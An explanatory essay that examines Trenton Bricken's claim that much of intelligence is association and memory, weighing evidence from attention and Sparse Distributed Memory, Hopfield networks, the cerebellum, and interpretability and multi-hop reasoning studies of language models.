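# Trenton Bricken's view that much of intelligence is association and memory

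## What Bricken claimed and what he meant by association

An association is a learned link by which one pattern calls up another, as when smoke brings fire to mind or a few notes bring back the rest of a song. David Hume explained much of human thought by such links. In the 1960s and 70s, researchers began to develop formal models of memories that work this way, and Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, traces a line from those models to present-day AI.

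Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024 that most intelligence is pattern matching and that a hierarchy of associative memories can do a lot of it. One reason he thought so came from his research on attention, the central operation of the transformer, which is the neural network design behind Claude and ChatGPT. As a graduate student, he had shown that attention closely approximates a memory model from the 1980s that resembles the wiring of the cerebellum.

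Bricken earned his doctorate in systems biology at Harvard with the thesis *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025). At the time of the podcast, he worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer how neural networks arrive at their outputs. According to The Transmitter's profile *Trenton Bricken*, he has since moved to the company's Alignment Science team, where he works on getting Claude to audit AI models for misalignment.

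### The exchange with Patel

Bricken made the remark in answer to a question about where reasoning happens. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, Patel asked him how storing raw information differs from reasoning with it inside these models. "I don't have a super crisp answer for you here," Bricken replied. He said only that the two ends of a model correspond to pieces of text and that "higher level processing" goes on in between. The conversation then turned to the anatomy of transformers and of the cerebellum for about seven minutes, until Patel asked again where the reasoning is, if attention amounts to looking up relevant memories.

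This time Bricken gave what he called "maybe my hot take", adding that he did not know how hot it was: "most intelligence is pattern matching", and "a hierarchy of associative memories" lets you do a lot of really good pattern matching. Later in the same answer he extended the point from attention to the other main component of a transformer, the MLP layer, and called this "an argument that association is all you need". (The phrase plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.)

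Two phrases associated with the view did not originate with Bricken. "Intelligence is just associations" is the podcast's title for that chapter of the episode. "Associations all the way down" comes from Patel, who used it while asking whether people should worry less about superintelligence if Bricken was right. Bricken took up Patel's phrase nearly two hours later, after Patel objected that an induction head, a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it, does not reason. Bricken suggested chaining together many such circuits "that have different rules for how to relate information". A few minutes later he used the phrase again, but conditionally ("if we buy this"), so quoting it as his thesis overstates his certainty.

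### What an associative memory does

An associative memory is a store that you search by similarity. Given a noisy or partial pattern, it returns the best match or whatever the best match points to. Ordinary computer memory needs an exact address, and an address off by one digit fetches something unrelated. In transformers, the pattern you search with is called the query, the address it is compared with is the key, and the content returned is the value.

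Bricken illustrated both uses. If he sees Patel's face through rain and cloud, the blurred view is the query, and he can gradually update it towards his memory of the face until the noise is gone. The key and value are both the face. In his alphabet example, the key and value are different letters. He queries with A and gets B, then queries with B and gets C, and can continue through the whole sequence because each value is also the next key.

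His remaining example, the wedding ring, is about abstraction. A ring looks nothing like a marriage, yet it calls up many other associations. In Bricken's account, a learner starts with basic links between objects in the world, chains them, and ends up with items that stand for whole bundles of others. This is the "hierarchy" of the hot take, which he covered in about a sentence. The ring shows that people have such abstractions, which is uncontroversial, but it doesn't explain how a learner forms them, which is a harder question.

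Association differs from both rote memorisation and rule-following. A purely rote memory returns a stored item only for the exact cue. An associative memory that links each letter to the next will return B even for a smudged A in unfamiliar handwriting, because the smudge is closer to A than to any other letter. So it generalises a little. A rule generalises further. Spreadsheet columns are labelled A to Z, then AA, AB and so on, and anyone who understands the system can work out that RA follows QZ without ever having seen it. A memory of whole labels may hold nothing useful near QZ, but two small lookups would give the answer, one that turns Z into A and signals a carry, and one that turns Q into R. A few associations can therefore mimic a rule, provided something sends the right query to the right place at the right time. Much of the argument over Bricken's view is about what that something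 is and whether it, too, is association.

Bricken does not draw a sharp line between association and computation. Late in the episode he brought up vector symbolic architectures, models from computational neuroscience in which long vectors serve as symbols. One operation adds vectors together so that a single vector holds several items. Another binds one vector to a second. With binary vectors the binding operation is XOR, which compares two strings digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. Binding 1010 to 0110 gives 1100. XORing that result with either original vector gives back the other, so each can be used to retrieve its partner. Bricken likened this to the keys and values of attention. He added that the two operations together give a Turing-complete system, which can in principle carry out any computation.

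That supports his claim less than it may seem. If association includes everything such a system can do, then it can do what rules do, but so can any general-purpose computer, and "intelligence is association" no longer excludes any account of intelligence. The claim has content only if association means something narrower, closer to the examples of the face and the alphabet.

### The parts of a transformer

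A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its basic task is to predict the next token. Bricken compares what happens in between to a boat going down a river. The boat is the current query, say at the end of "the cat sat on the", and it can pick up passengers, which represent information, from little side streams along the way. By the end it should be carrying enough information to predict "mat".

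The river is the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text. Each layer reads this vector, x, computes an update, u, and passes on x + u. A layer with no useful update to make can leave x almost unchanged. Sholto Douglas, the other guest and then a Google researcher, compared the stream to a computer's working memory. It can carry a lot of information at once because a long vector has room for many directions, each representing something. Interpretability researchers call these directions features.

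The side streams are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It forms a query at the current position, compares it with the keys of the tokens so far, and returns an average of their values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. In Bricken's simple example, a head in the first layer attends equally to tokens 1, 2 and 4, whose values are v₁, v₂ and v₄, and adds (v₁ + v₂ + v₄)/3 to the stream. The next layer forms its query from a vector that already contains this mixture, so it can search for a combination that no single token contained. By the deeper layers, every query, key and value draws on mixtures of mixtures. Bricken thought that people who don't do this research tend to overlook how rich those vectors become.

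A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, often called a feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. Anything it adds to what the stream already holds must therefore come from its weights, the numbers fixed by training. This is why researchers often interpret it as long-term memory. Attention can supply the information that the sentence is about a cat, while the MLP layers can supply what the model learned in training about where cats sit. Bricken notes in the thesis that these layers hold roughly two thirds of a transformer's parameters.

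### The argument in steps

Bricken was talking off the cuff and never set the argument out formally. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Attention is close to an associative memory.
2. MLP layers act as a long-term associative memory.
3. Brains contain a similar circuit, notably in the cerebellum.
4. Associations chain and stack, so that one lookup shapes the next and simple links combine into abstract ones.
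5. Chained associations yield what people call reasoning.

Therefore most intelligence is pattern matching.

These steps are not equally well supported. The similarity between attention and associative memory is a mathematical result that holds under stated conditions. The memory model is Sparse Distributed Memory (SDM), which Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. Kanerva had already noticed its resemblance to the cerebellum.

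For the MLP layers, Bricken relies on other groups' experiments. In one, from 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with extra, permanent keys and values learned in the attention layers. The altered model performed about as well as the original. This is good evidence for the second step because it shows that an associative memory can replace an MLP layer, but it doesn't quite show that an ordinary MLP layer works the same way inside.

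Stacking fits the comparison with SDM less well than the podcast suggests. In his thesis, Bricken lists it as a difference between SDM and the transformer that "remains to be reconciled". Classic SDM stores patterns whose addresses and contents are known in advance, but above its first layer a transformer has to learn what should serve as a key and what as a value. The correspondence with Kanerva's model therefore breaks down at the "hierarchy" in the hot take. A defender can reply that learning which things to associate is still learning associations. That seems fair, but it means that the training process, and not the lookup alone, accounts for a good part of the result.

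Bricken's argument depends most on the step from chains to reasoning, which is also the step he supports least in the podcast. When Patel asked whether even Sherlock Holmes's deductions were just higher-level association, Bricken answered "I think so" and sketched how a transformer might manage them. Even if the first four steps are all true, "association" could describe the parts well without describing the whole well. Similarly, a processor consists of switches, but we learn little about a spreadsheet by knowing that it runs on them.

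A single clear case of thinking that association cannot supply would refute the claim that "association is all you need", but not the more modest claim that "most intelligence is pattern matching". Bricken moved from the modest claim to the strong one within a single answer, hedging as he went. The modest one looks like the fairer account of what he was prepared to defend. Poggio is a better source for the strong claim stated without a "maybe", as he calls associative memory "the central computational primitive underlying both biological and artificial intelligence".

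Patel also asked what would show the picture to be wrong, and what else could be going on in these models if not features being added and changed, with associations all the way down. Bricken found it hard to say, partly because "the question feels almost too slippery", but he named some findings that would trouble him. Features might turn out merely to cluster the data, with no higher-level associations among them. Or researchers might strongly turn up a feature that supposedly stood for marriage and see no change in the model's output. These are real tests of whether features exist and have causal effects, but a model could pass them all and still combine its features in a way better described as a rule than as association.

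### The thesis and later statements

A year after the podcast, Bricken wrote in the introduction to his thesis that any intelligence must extract meaningful signal from large amounts of noisy data, remember what will be useful, store it so that it is easy to retrieve when relevant, and use it to achieve future goals. An associative memory is well suited to all of these tasks except the last. Cleaning up a face in the rain, for example, is a case of extracting signal from noise. But a memory only returns whatever matches the query, and something has to choose a query that serves the goal. Bricken also wrote there that scientists do not fully understand "how reasoning unfolds at a mechanistic level", which suggests he did not think chained association had settled the matter. He tied the chapters together with the theme of sparsity, the fact that only a small fraction of neurons are active at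 any time. Association appears mostly in the chapters on memory.

Patel interviewed Bricken and Douglas again in May 2025, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* By then Anthropic's interpretability researchers could trace circuits, groups of features that work together across a model's layers, and Bricken talked mostly about those. His description of "lookup table features" that a model uses to add numbers sounded like his old view. But he also suggested that, as a model gets smarter over training, it may replace a short path from the word "bomb" to a refusal with a "deeper reasoning circuit". The deeper path goes from the word to recognizing that someone wants to make a bomb, then to judging the request harmful, and only then to refusing. In 2024 he would presumably have called both paths association, one longer than the other. His newer wording contrasts imitation with reasoning, though the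 reasoning he described is still a chain of steps in which each calls up the next. He seems not to have repeated or withdrawn the hot take since.

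## Attention as associative memory, and the link to the cerebellum

Pentti Kanerva designed Sparse Distributed Memory (SDM) to solve the "best match problem" of quickly finding, among many memories, the one closest to a noisy cue. He wanted a solution that real neurons could carry out, so he respected constraints such as Dale's law, under which a synapse can't switch between exciting and inhibiting. In his first semester of graduate school, Bricken connected SDM to transformers in a final project for Cengiz Pehlevan's class at Harvard. The project became Bricken and Pehlevan's *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021).

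### How SDM writes and reads

An address in SDM is a string of n bits. The Hamming distance between two addresses is the number of positions where they differ, so 1010 and 0110 are 2 apart. The memory consists of neurons with fixed, random addresses. There are far fewer neurons than possible addresses, which is why Kanerva called it sparse. The standard setting has 1,000-bit addresses and a million neurons.

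To store a pattern, SDM adds its content to every neuron within distance d of its address. A neuron near several patterns holds the sum of their contents. To read, SDM adds up the sums held by all neurons within distance d of the query and sets each digit of the answer to the majority value.

A pattern close to the query was stored in many of the neurons that now respond, so it carries more weight in the vote. Each neuron is either in range or out of range, so the weight depends on how many neurons lie in the overlap of two spheres of radius d, one around the query and one around the pattern's address.

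A small case shows how the count behaves. Take 10-bit addresses and d = 3, and suppose there is a neuron at every one of the 1,024 possible addresses. Each sphere then holds 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 addresses. The overlap shrinks as the query moves away from the pattern:

| Distance from query to pattern | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses in both spheres | 176 | 92 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

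At distance 6, the query and the pattern disagree in six positions. An address in both spheres can differ from each of them in at most three positions, so it must match the query in exactly three of the six, match the pattern in the other three, and match both everywhere else. There are 20 ways to choose the three positions, so the spheres share 20 addresses. At distance 8, no address can be within three positions of both the query and the pattern.

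Suppose the memory holds pattern A, 2 bits from the query, and pattern B, 6 bits away. A gets 92/(92 + 20), or 82%, of the weight, and B gets 18%. Where their contents differ, the weighted majority matches A, so a single read returns A's content exactly.

### From overlapping spheres to softmax

In the table, the overlap roughly halves with each of the first two steps. A quantity that shrinks by a constant factor at each step is exponential, and attention weights its keys by an exponential too. If the query has similarity sᵢ to key i, the weight on that key's value is

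exp(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ).

This is the softmax function. A larger β puts more of the weight on the best match. With similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and β = 10, the weights are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. With β = 1, they are 47%, 32% and 21%, which is closer to a plain average than to a lookup.

To connect the two formulas, Bricken and Pehlevan scale every query and key to length 1, so similarity runs from −1 to 1. A Hamming distance h then corresponds to a similarity s of about 1 − 2h/n. In the 10-bit example, A has similarity 0.6 and B has −0.2, and a softmax with β = 1.9 gives A 82% of the weight, the same as counting neurons. In general, the overlap is close to c × exp(βs) for some constant c. The constant cancels when each weight is divided by the total, which leaves the softmax used in attention.

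The match isn't exact, because SDM gives no weight to a pattern more than 2d away, while softmax always gives a little. This hardly matters in practice, because the softmax weight is already close to zero at that distance. Bricken and Pehlevan also tried to derive the exponential directly by replacing the binomial counts with bell curves, with what they describe as "moderate" success. Their simulations are more convincing. They stored 1,024 random patterns, corrupted the queries, and compared several versions of SDM with softmax versions fitted to them. SDM and softmax recovered the original patterns about equally well at almost every radius.

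So the first premise holds mathematically, provided the vectors have equal length and β suits the radius. The result is more surprising for SDM than for transformers, because attention's designers chose to include an exponential, while in SDM something close to one emerges from neurons that only switch on or off.

### Evidence from trained models

Some value of β will fit a wide range of SDM memories, so Bricken and Pehlevan next asked whether trained models learn values that a sensible memory would use. They calculated three reference radii for 64-dimensional attention. The memory stores the most patterns at a radius of 5, recalls most reliably from a clean query at 11, and tolerates the most noise in the query at 15. A smaller radius corresponds to a larger β.

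They then looked at translation models that normalise their queries and keys and learn β during training. Across five translation tasks, the attention heads learned β values between 10 and 25. These are around the reference values for clean recall and noise tolerance, and well below the 35.5 that would maximise storage, which makes sense because the models' queries are usually noisy.

It is fairly weak evidence, though. The reference radii assume random patterns, but attention learns far from random ones. A head with a very low β would blur all its inputs together, and one with a very high β would copy a single input, so most accounts of attention would predict a β in between.

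The check on GPT-2 is less direct, because that model has no learned β. Bricken and Pehlevan ran eight texts through two versions of it and inferred an effective β for each attention head from the largest match score that head produced. Nearly all the values fell between 3 and 12. Bricken and Pehlevan treat these as lower bounds, since the eight texts may not contain a head's best possible match.

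They also say that SDM predicted query-key normalisation, the technique used in the translation models. But other researchers had already published it, so SDM predicted it only in the sense that the theory implied it. The technique did improve translation, but the gains were "not dramatic".

One of their side findings is that some values in GPT-2 that receive little attention are very long vectors. A value of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a value of length 1 that gets all the attention. This complicates the view of attention as retrieval, because the weights alone don't show what a head has retrieved.

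The most important limit on Bricken's larger claim, which needs a hierarchy of memories, is still that SDM does not explain how stacked layers learn their keys and values. The paper's tests on images show how much depends on that learning. When Bricken and Pehlevan stored raw pixels, both SDM and attention retrieved poorly, because a handwritten 5 has thousands of near neighbours among the other 5s. Retrieval improved greatly once they trained a projection that mapped each image to 64 numbers and spread similar images apart. The projection left the lookup unchanged but improved the measure of similarity, which SDM takes as given and a transformer learns anew at every layer. Bricken and Pehlevan think SDM could benefit from hierarchy, and they suggest working out how it might learn its higher-level keys and values.

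### The Hopfield result and later work

The first premise doesn't depend on SDM alone. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. Starting from a noisy pattern, the network rolls downhill to the nearest stored one. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues published a version with continuous values and a different energy function. If X holds the stored patterns and ξ is the current state, one update gives

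new ξ = X softmax(βXᵀξ).

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains that one such step is exactly one attention operation when learned weights produce the queries, keys and values. This is a closer match than SDM's. The change of energy function also raises capacity, from a number of patterns roughly proportional to their dimension in a classical Hopfield network to about 2 to the power of half the dimension in the exponential kind, or some four billion patterns at dimension 64.

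Later researchers have mostly treated the link as settled and built on it. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026), a paper on memory hardware, describes attention as equivalent to certain associative memories with the right activation function. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) derives ordinary self-attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network, then uses the general version to design a new attention layer that passes its match scores to the next. The theory led to a new design, which is better evidence that it is useful than the equation alone.

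*Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) objects that a Hopfield network stores each memory as a separate energy minimum, with nothing leading from one to another. The network can clean up a blurred face, but it can't get from A to B in the alphabet. The comparison with attention still holds, because attention's values can differ from its keys, and SDM can also store B at A's address. But the exact Hopfield result is about completing patterns, and Bricken's argument depends on links between them. *Predictive Associative Memory* adds a separate predictor that learns those links from what occurs close together in time.

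### MLP layers as memory

The second premise extends the comparison to MLP layers. An SDM neuron compares the query with its address and, if they are close enough, outputs what it has stored. An MLP neuron similarly compares the input with its incoming weights, switches on to some degree, and adds its outgoing weights to the result. Kanerva pointed out the resemblance in 1993. On this reading, attention keeps every pattern in the current text separate and retrieves them accurately, but loses them when the text is gone. The MLP layer keeps its patterns permanently, but many of them share the same neurons and blur together. This blurring may help the model generalise, since a sum of similar patterns can act as a prototype.

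The shared form is weak evidence by itself, because any network with one hidden layer has it, including one trained to do arithmetic. Stronger evidence comes from the experiment that replaced MLP layers with permanent keys and values, and from the finding that in the later layers of some transformers up to 90% of MLP neurons are inactive at a time, much as in SDM. Attention weights can also store learned associations, so the division "attention for the present, MLP for the past" is only approximate. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI, describes a small two-layer transformer that stored learned word pairs in the output weights of its attention block.

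Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, made an MLP behave like SDM by keeping only the most active neurons on, removing the bias terms, scaling inputs and weights to equal length, and allowing no negative weights. They tested it on Split CIFAR10, in which a network learns ten classes of small photographs two at a time and tends to forget the earlier ones. With 10,000 neurons, a standard network finished at 21% accuracy across all ten classes, about what it would score by remembering only the last two. The SDM version reached 71%. Combined with a method that protects the weights most important to earlier classes, it reached 86%, against 93% for a network that saw all the classes at once. A model of the fruit fly's brain, which its designers hadn't realised was a form of SDM, scored 82%.

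These results support the idea that sparse, cerebellum-like wiring protects old associations. They give less support to the claim that ordinary MLP layers already work as SDM, since the standard network forgot almost everything. In a smaller version of the test, removing only the equal-length rule cut accuracy from 63% to 20%.

The method also relied on fixed image representations. In early attempts to train SDM layers together with the rest of a network, many neurons never became active and the protection against forgetting failed. Bricken and colleagues think this happened largely because the representations kept changing during training. This is similar to the stacking problem, in that the memory works when something else has already determined what its addresses mean.

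### The cerebellum

The cerebellum lies at the back of the brain, below the cortex, and is best known for coordinating movement. Each step in SDM has a plausible counterpart there. Mossy fibres bring in the query. Granule cells act as the neurons with addresses, and fire when the query is close enough to their address. Each granule cell has a long fibre that meets thousands of Purkinje cells, and these synapses hold the memory. Climbing fibres deliver the content to write, and a synapse changes when its granule cell and the climbing fibre are active together. Each Purkinje cell then adds up its inputs and fires or stays silent, which gives the majority vote.

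The fruit fly's mushroom body has a similar layout to the cerebellum. Kenyon cells correspond to granule cells, dopamine neurons to climbing fibres, and output neurons to Purkinje cells. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, also described the mushroom body as a centre of associative learning in his conversation with Patel, *Adam Marblestone*. Its dopamine signals train groups of neurons to link what the fly senses with whether food or harm is about to follow.

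Bricken put the comparison more strongly when he talked to Patel. He called Kanerva's circuit "identical" to the core of the cerebellum and said that "basically every organism" has it. His papers are more careful. Bricken and Pehlevan mention many species, including numerous insects and possibly cephalopods, and they list several gaps:

- Purkinje cells can store the time interval that goes with a memory, and SDM has nothing that does this.
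- It is unclear how mossy and climbing fibres synchronise well enough for the synapses to learn.
- A granule cell has only sparse connections, while a neuron in the original SDM compares its whole address with the input. Later variants of SDM offer an explanation.
- Matching the precision of 64-dimensional attention would take a neuron at every possible address, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them, which is vastly more than the cerebellum has.

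The 2023 paper assigns roles to five cell types but leaves out basket cells and the deep cerebellar nuclei, through which the cerebellar cortex sends its output. Bricken also told Patel that the cerebellum has something like a residual stream, because its inputs travel both through the circuit and straight to its end point. If that end point is the deep nuclei, this comparison relies on a structure he has not yet mapped.

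Bricken used several facts about the cerebellum to argue that it does more than control movement. They hold up unevenly.

Bricken said the cerebellum holds 70% of the brain's neurons, which is probably too low. His thesis gives about 80%, and the review *The meningeal–cerebellar axis* gives up to 80% in humans and about 60% in mice. But most of these neurons are tiny granule cells, the cerebellum takes up only about a tenth of the brain's volume, and a count of neurons doesn't measure their contribution to thought.

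Bricken has repeated a neuroscientist's remark that the cerebellum is "almost always active" in brain scans. The broader point is sound, because imaging shows cerebellar activity in cognitive tasks that involve no movement, according to the review *The cognitive cerebellum*, and damage to the cerebellum can impair planning, spatial thinking and language. In *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026) write that the cerebellum's role in cognition is firmly established but that the exact nature of that role is still unknown.

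Bricken mentioned a PET study in which the cerebellum "lights up a lot" during next-word prediction, but he didn't name the study. Even if he remembered it correctly, a scan shows where the brain is active, not which algorithm it is running.

Bricken said that people with a damaged cerebellum are much more likely to have autism. The association is real, and it is clearest for injury around birth. Reviews such as *Cerebellar Abnormalities* mostly describe cerebellar differences in autistic people, rather than autism in people with cerebellar damage. Neither kind of evidence bears specifically on associative memory.

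People born without a cerebellum are a harder test of this view. Some learn to walk and talk, while others have more serious difficulties. A brain that develops without a cerebellum may also compensate in ways an injured adult brain can't. Still, these cases show that a person can think and use language without this circuit.

### What similar wiring can show

Bricken's main biological argument was a "three way convergence" between Kanerva's solution to a memory problem, the wiring of the cerebellum and the most successful design in AI, which all seem to work in much the same way. In his thesis, he wrote of "convergent evolution towards a shared computational strategy". If the three really are independent, the convergence suggests that similarity-weighted lookup is a good way to store and retrieve information.

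The resemblance to the cerebellum is much weaker evidence about general intelligence. A fruit fly has the same basic circuit but lacks general intelligence, so the circuit isn't sufficient. Cases of people born without a cerebellum suggest that the circuit isn't necessary either, at least in that part of the brain. Bricken could answer that the cortex performs the same operation with different wiring. That may be true, but the cerebellum can't be the evidence for it. When Patel asked Marblestone about a brain equivalent of attention, Marblestone looked to the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and said, "I don't know how transformer-like it is".

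*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* calls the resemblance between Hopfield-style attention and the brain's associative memory a "functional analogy", and finds no biological basis for how such layers learn when a whole network is trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights from errors at the output. SDM has a better claim to biological detail, but its classic write rule only adds up contents at addresses it already has. Marblestone suspects that AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain is trained to do, and that evolution built many specific learning signals that switch on at different stages of development. If he is right, two brains with the same memory circuit could differ greatly in intelligence because they learn to store different things in it.

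## Whether chained associations amount to reasoning and planning

Patel objected to Bricken's view with the example of Sherlock Holmes, who sees a few details and works out who committed the crime. Patel said Holmes is smart because of the "deductive connection" between pieces of information, which seems to be more than an association.

Bricken replied that Holmes would hold all the clues in a very long working memory and keep querying it as he developed a theory. In transformer terms, the theory moves through the residual stream while attention heads search the clues and MLP layers supply background facts. Each result changes the stream, so later layers can make more sophisticated queries.

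A scene from "The Red-Headed League" shows how chained associations could amount to reasoning. Holmes sees that a client has a tattoo of a fish with pink-stained scales and a Chinese coin on his watch chain, and concludes that the man has been to China. On Bricken's account, an attention head picks out the tattoo, and an MLP layer supplies the fact that tattooists in China stain scales this way. The residual stream now carries "China", so a later layer can pick out the coin, which until then was one detail among dozens, as something else Chinese.

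Holmes is choosing the best explanation for several clues. He calls this deduction, but true premises guarantee the conclusion of a valid deduction, and the client could have bought the coin in London. A similarity-weighted memory is well suited to choosing explanations because weak matches to the same hypothesis add up. A mathematical proof would be a harder case for Bricken, because one invalid step ruins a proof, and a memory returns its best match whether or not that match is a valid step.

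### The induction head

Patel later asked what a reasoning circuit would look like if researchers found one. Bricken offered the induction head as one of the simplest. In his example, a text mentions "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley" and later has "Mr." followed by a blank. The head looks for an earlier "Mr." and copies the word that came after it. (Strictly, that word is "and", so the head would have to accept "Mrs." as a near match to reach "Dursley".)

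The circuit needs two layers. In the simpler text "Mr. Dursley left. Mr.", a first-layer head at each position copies in the previous token, so the vector at "Dursley" also records that "Mr." came before it. In the second layer, a head at the last "Mr." looks up a token that follows "Mr.", using the record from the first lookup as the key. It matches "Dursley" and copies it.

When Patel objected that this wasn't reasoning, Bricken asked him what he would call reasoning, then suggested that such circuits could be chained. He also described a circuit that completes "Mary and Jim went to the store, Jim gave the object to" with "Mary". Some of its heads copy earlier words, and others suppress the copying. Without the suppression, a simple tally of associations might well favour Jim, whose name appears twice and most recently.

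Patel was right that few people would call copying a surname reasoning. But an induction head, unlike a stored link between two words, can copy a surname the model has never seen, because its rule is to repeat whatever followed the current word last time. That rule contains something like a variable, which critics of associationism have long argued that associations can't provide.

### Structure and variables

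The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known version of this argument in their 1988 paper "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture". Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If a thought were only a set of linked ideas, these would be the same thought, since both activate John, Mary and love. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the parts of a thought must have roles, and that thinking must involve processes that respond to those roles.

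Attention partly answers this objection. Tokens carry information about their position, so a head can treat the John before the verb differently from the John after it. Heads can also move content regardless of what it is, as the induction head does.

The vector symbolic architectures that Bricken likened to attention address it more directly. To store "John loves Mary", such a system binds John to a vector for the lover, binds Mary to a vector for the loved one, and adds the results. Swapping the names gives a different sum. To identify the lover, the system unbinds the lover vector from the sum and gets a noisy version of John, which an associative memory cleans up. In their 2021 paper, Bricken and Pehlevan look to these architectures for logical operations.

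In this design, the memory performs only the last step, finding the best match. A separate operation, binding, supplies the structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated this kind of reply. They argued that a network that implements symbols and roles might be the hardware of a symbol system, but doesn't show that thought is association. Bricken doesn't seem bothered by the overlap. He told Patel that "all of this feels like GOFAI", meaning good old-fashioned AI, the tradition of programming with explicit symbols and rules.

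Fodor and Pylyshyn also held that a mind that can think one of the two thoughts about John and Mary should automatically be able to think the other, so showing that structure is possible would not satisfy them. Researchers can test something similar in language models by checking whether a model that knows two facts can automatically combine them.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), including Bricken, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a replacement model that used 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons, traced which features influenced which, and tested their findings by changing features in the real model.

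The trace ran from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prompt it to say a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

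This is a very clear case of chained recall, and it supports Bricken's view. The model has an intermediate step, Texas, and replacing it changes the answer in the expected way. The researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so the answer came partly through Texas and partly from a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

However, the method takes the attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed. It can therefore show what the model did with the information its attention heads fetched, but it can't explain why the heads attended where they did, and Bricken's view requires that explanation.

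There is a similar gap in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum at around 92 on one path and, on another, uses a "lookup table" feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to get a final digit of 5. Together the two paths give 95. The same feature helps the model work out that volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959 came out in 1995. When the model completes (4 + 5) * 3, other features mark the 9 as an intermediate result. The lookup itself is plainly associative, but Lindsey and colleagues left open how the model recognises that a list of journal citations calls for addition.

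### Combining facts learned separately

The Dallas example uses facts that appear all over the internet, often together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (first titled "The Two-Hop Curse"), Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models without that advantage by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", keeping the two in separate documents. Then they asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

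The models had learned the individual facts and usually answered correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included 450 worked examples of combining such facts about other characters. Making one model, Llama 3 8B, store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help, and neither did training it to represent the spouse internally while it processed the question.

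Llama 3 8B did better in other versions of the test. It could combine invented facts when they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also sometimes link an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, to a real one, such as who created that language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly, which is low but well above chance.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in the middle item, "Hay", which is both the output of the first lookup and the input to the second. A representation that works well for producing the word "Hay" may work poorly for looking up facts about Hay. Bricken's alphabet example avoids this problem by assuming that the B that comes out of one lookup is the same B that goes into the next.

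*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides strong evidence for this explanation. Shi gave models new facts about real entities, such as that someone was now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the fact, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often named the old country's leader. Inside the models, the representation of "her country" was still more similar to that of the old country than to that of Japan.

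Shi then replaced the model's internal state at that phrase with the model's own representation of the new entity, and changed nothing else. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how it had learned the fact. Training the model to write new facts in this form from the start worked better. On the main test, it answered 71% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary training and 54% when the same kind of chain was built from facts it already knew.

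So the second lookup was intact, but the first had returned its answer in the wrong format. This supports Bricken's view, because a chain of memories would be expected to fail this way. The result offers less support for the idea that models meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, since the model completed only about half the chains even with familiar facts.

Small transformers trained from scratch show a related problem. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their eight-layer model could combine new pairs of facts only if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed no matter how long it was trained. The lower layers had learned to look up the fact, while the upper layers had learned only to turn the result of a lookup into an answer. The model found the item linking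 the two facts only after it had passed the layers that could use it to look up the second fact.

Bricken once dismissed the point that brains can loop and transformers can't, asking, "can you not just add more layers?" These results suggest that extra layers help only if they have learned the relevant facts in a usable form. Zhang and colleagues fixed the failure by running the text through the same layers twice. A looped model is also closer to Bricken's alphabet example, where every step queries the same memory.

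Larger models have become much better at combining facts without writing out the steps, even with no special training for it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine real facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones without writing out any reasoning, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly, so there is a small chance that some of it went undetected. No model in that test did much better than chance on four-step questions, but OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra can answer some four- and five-step questions.

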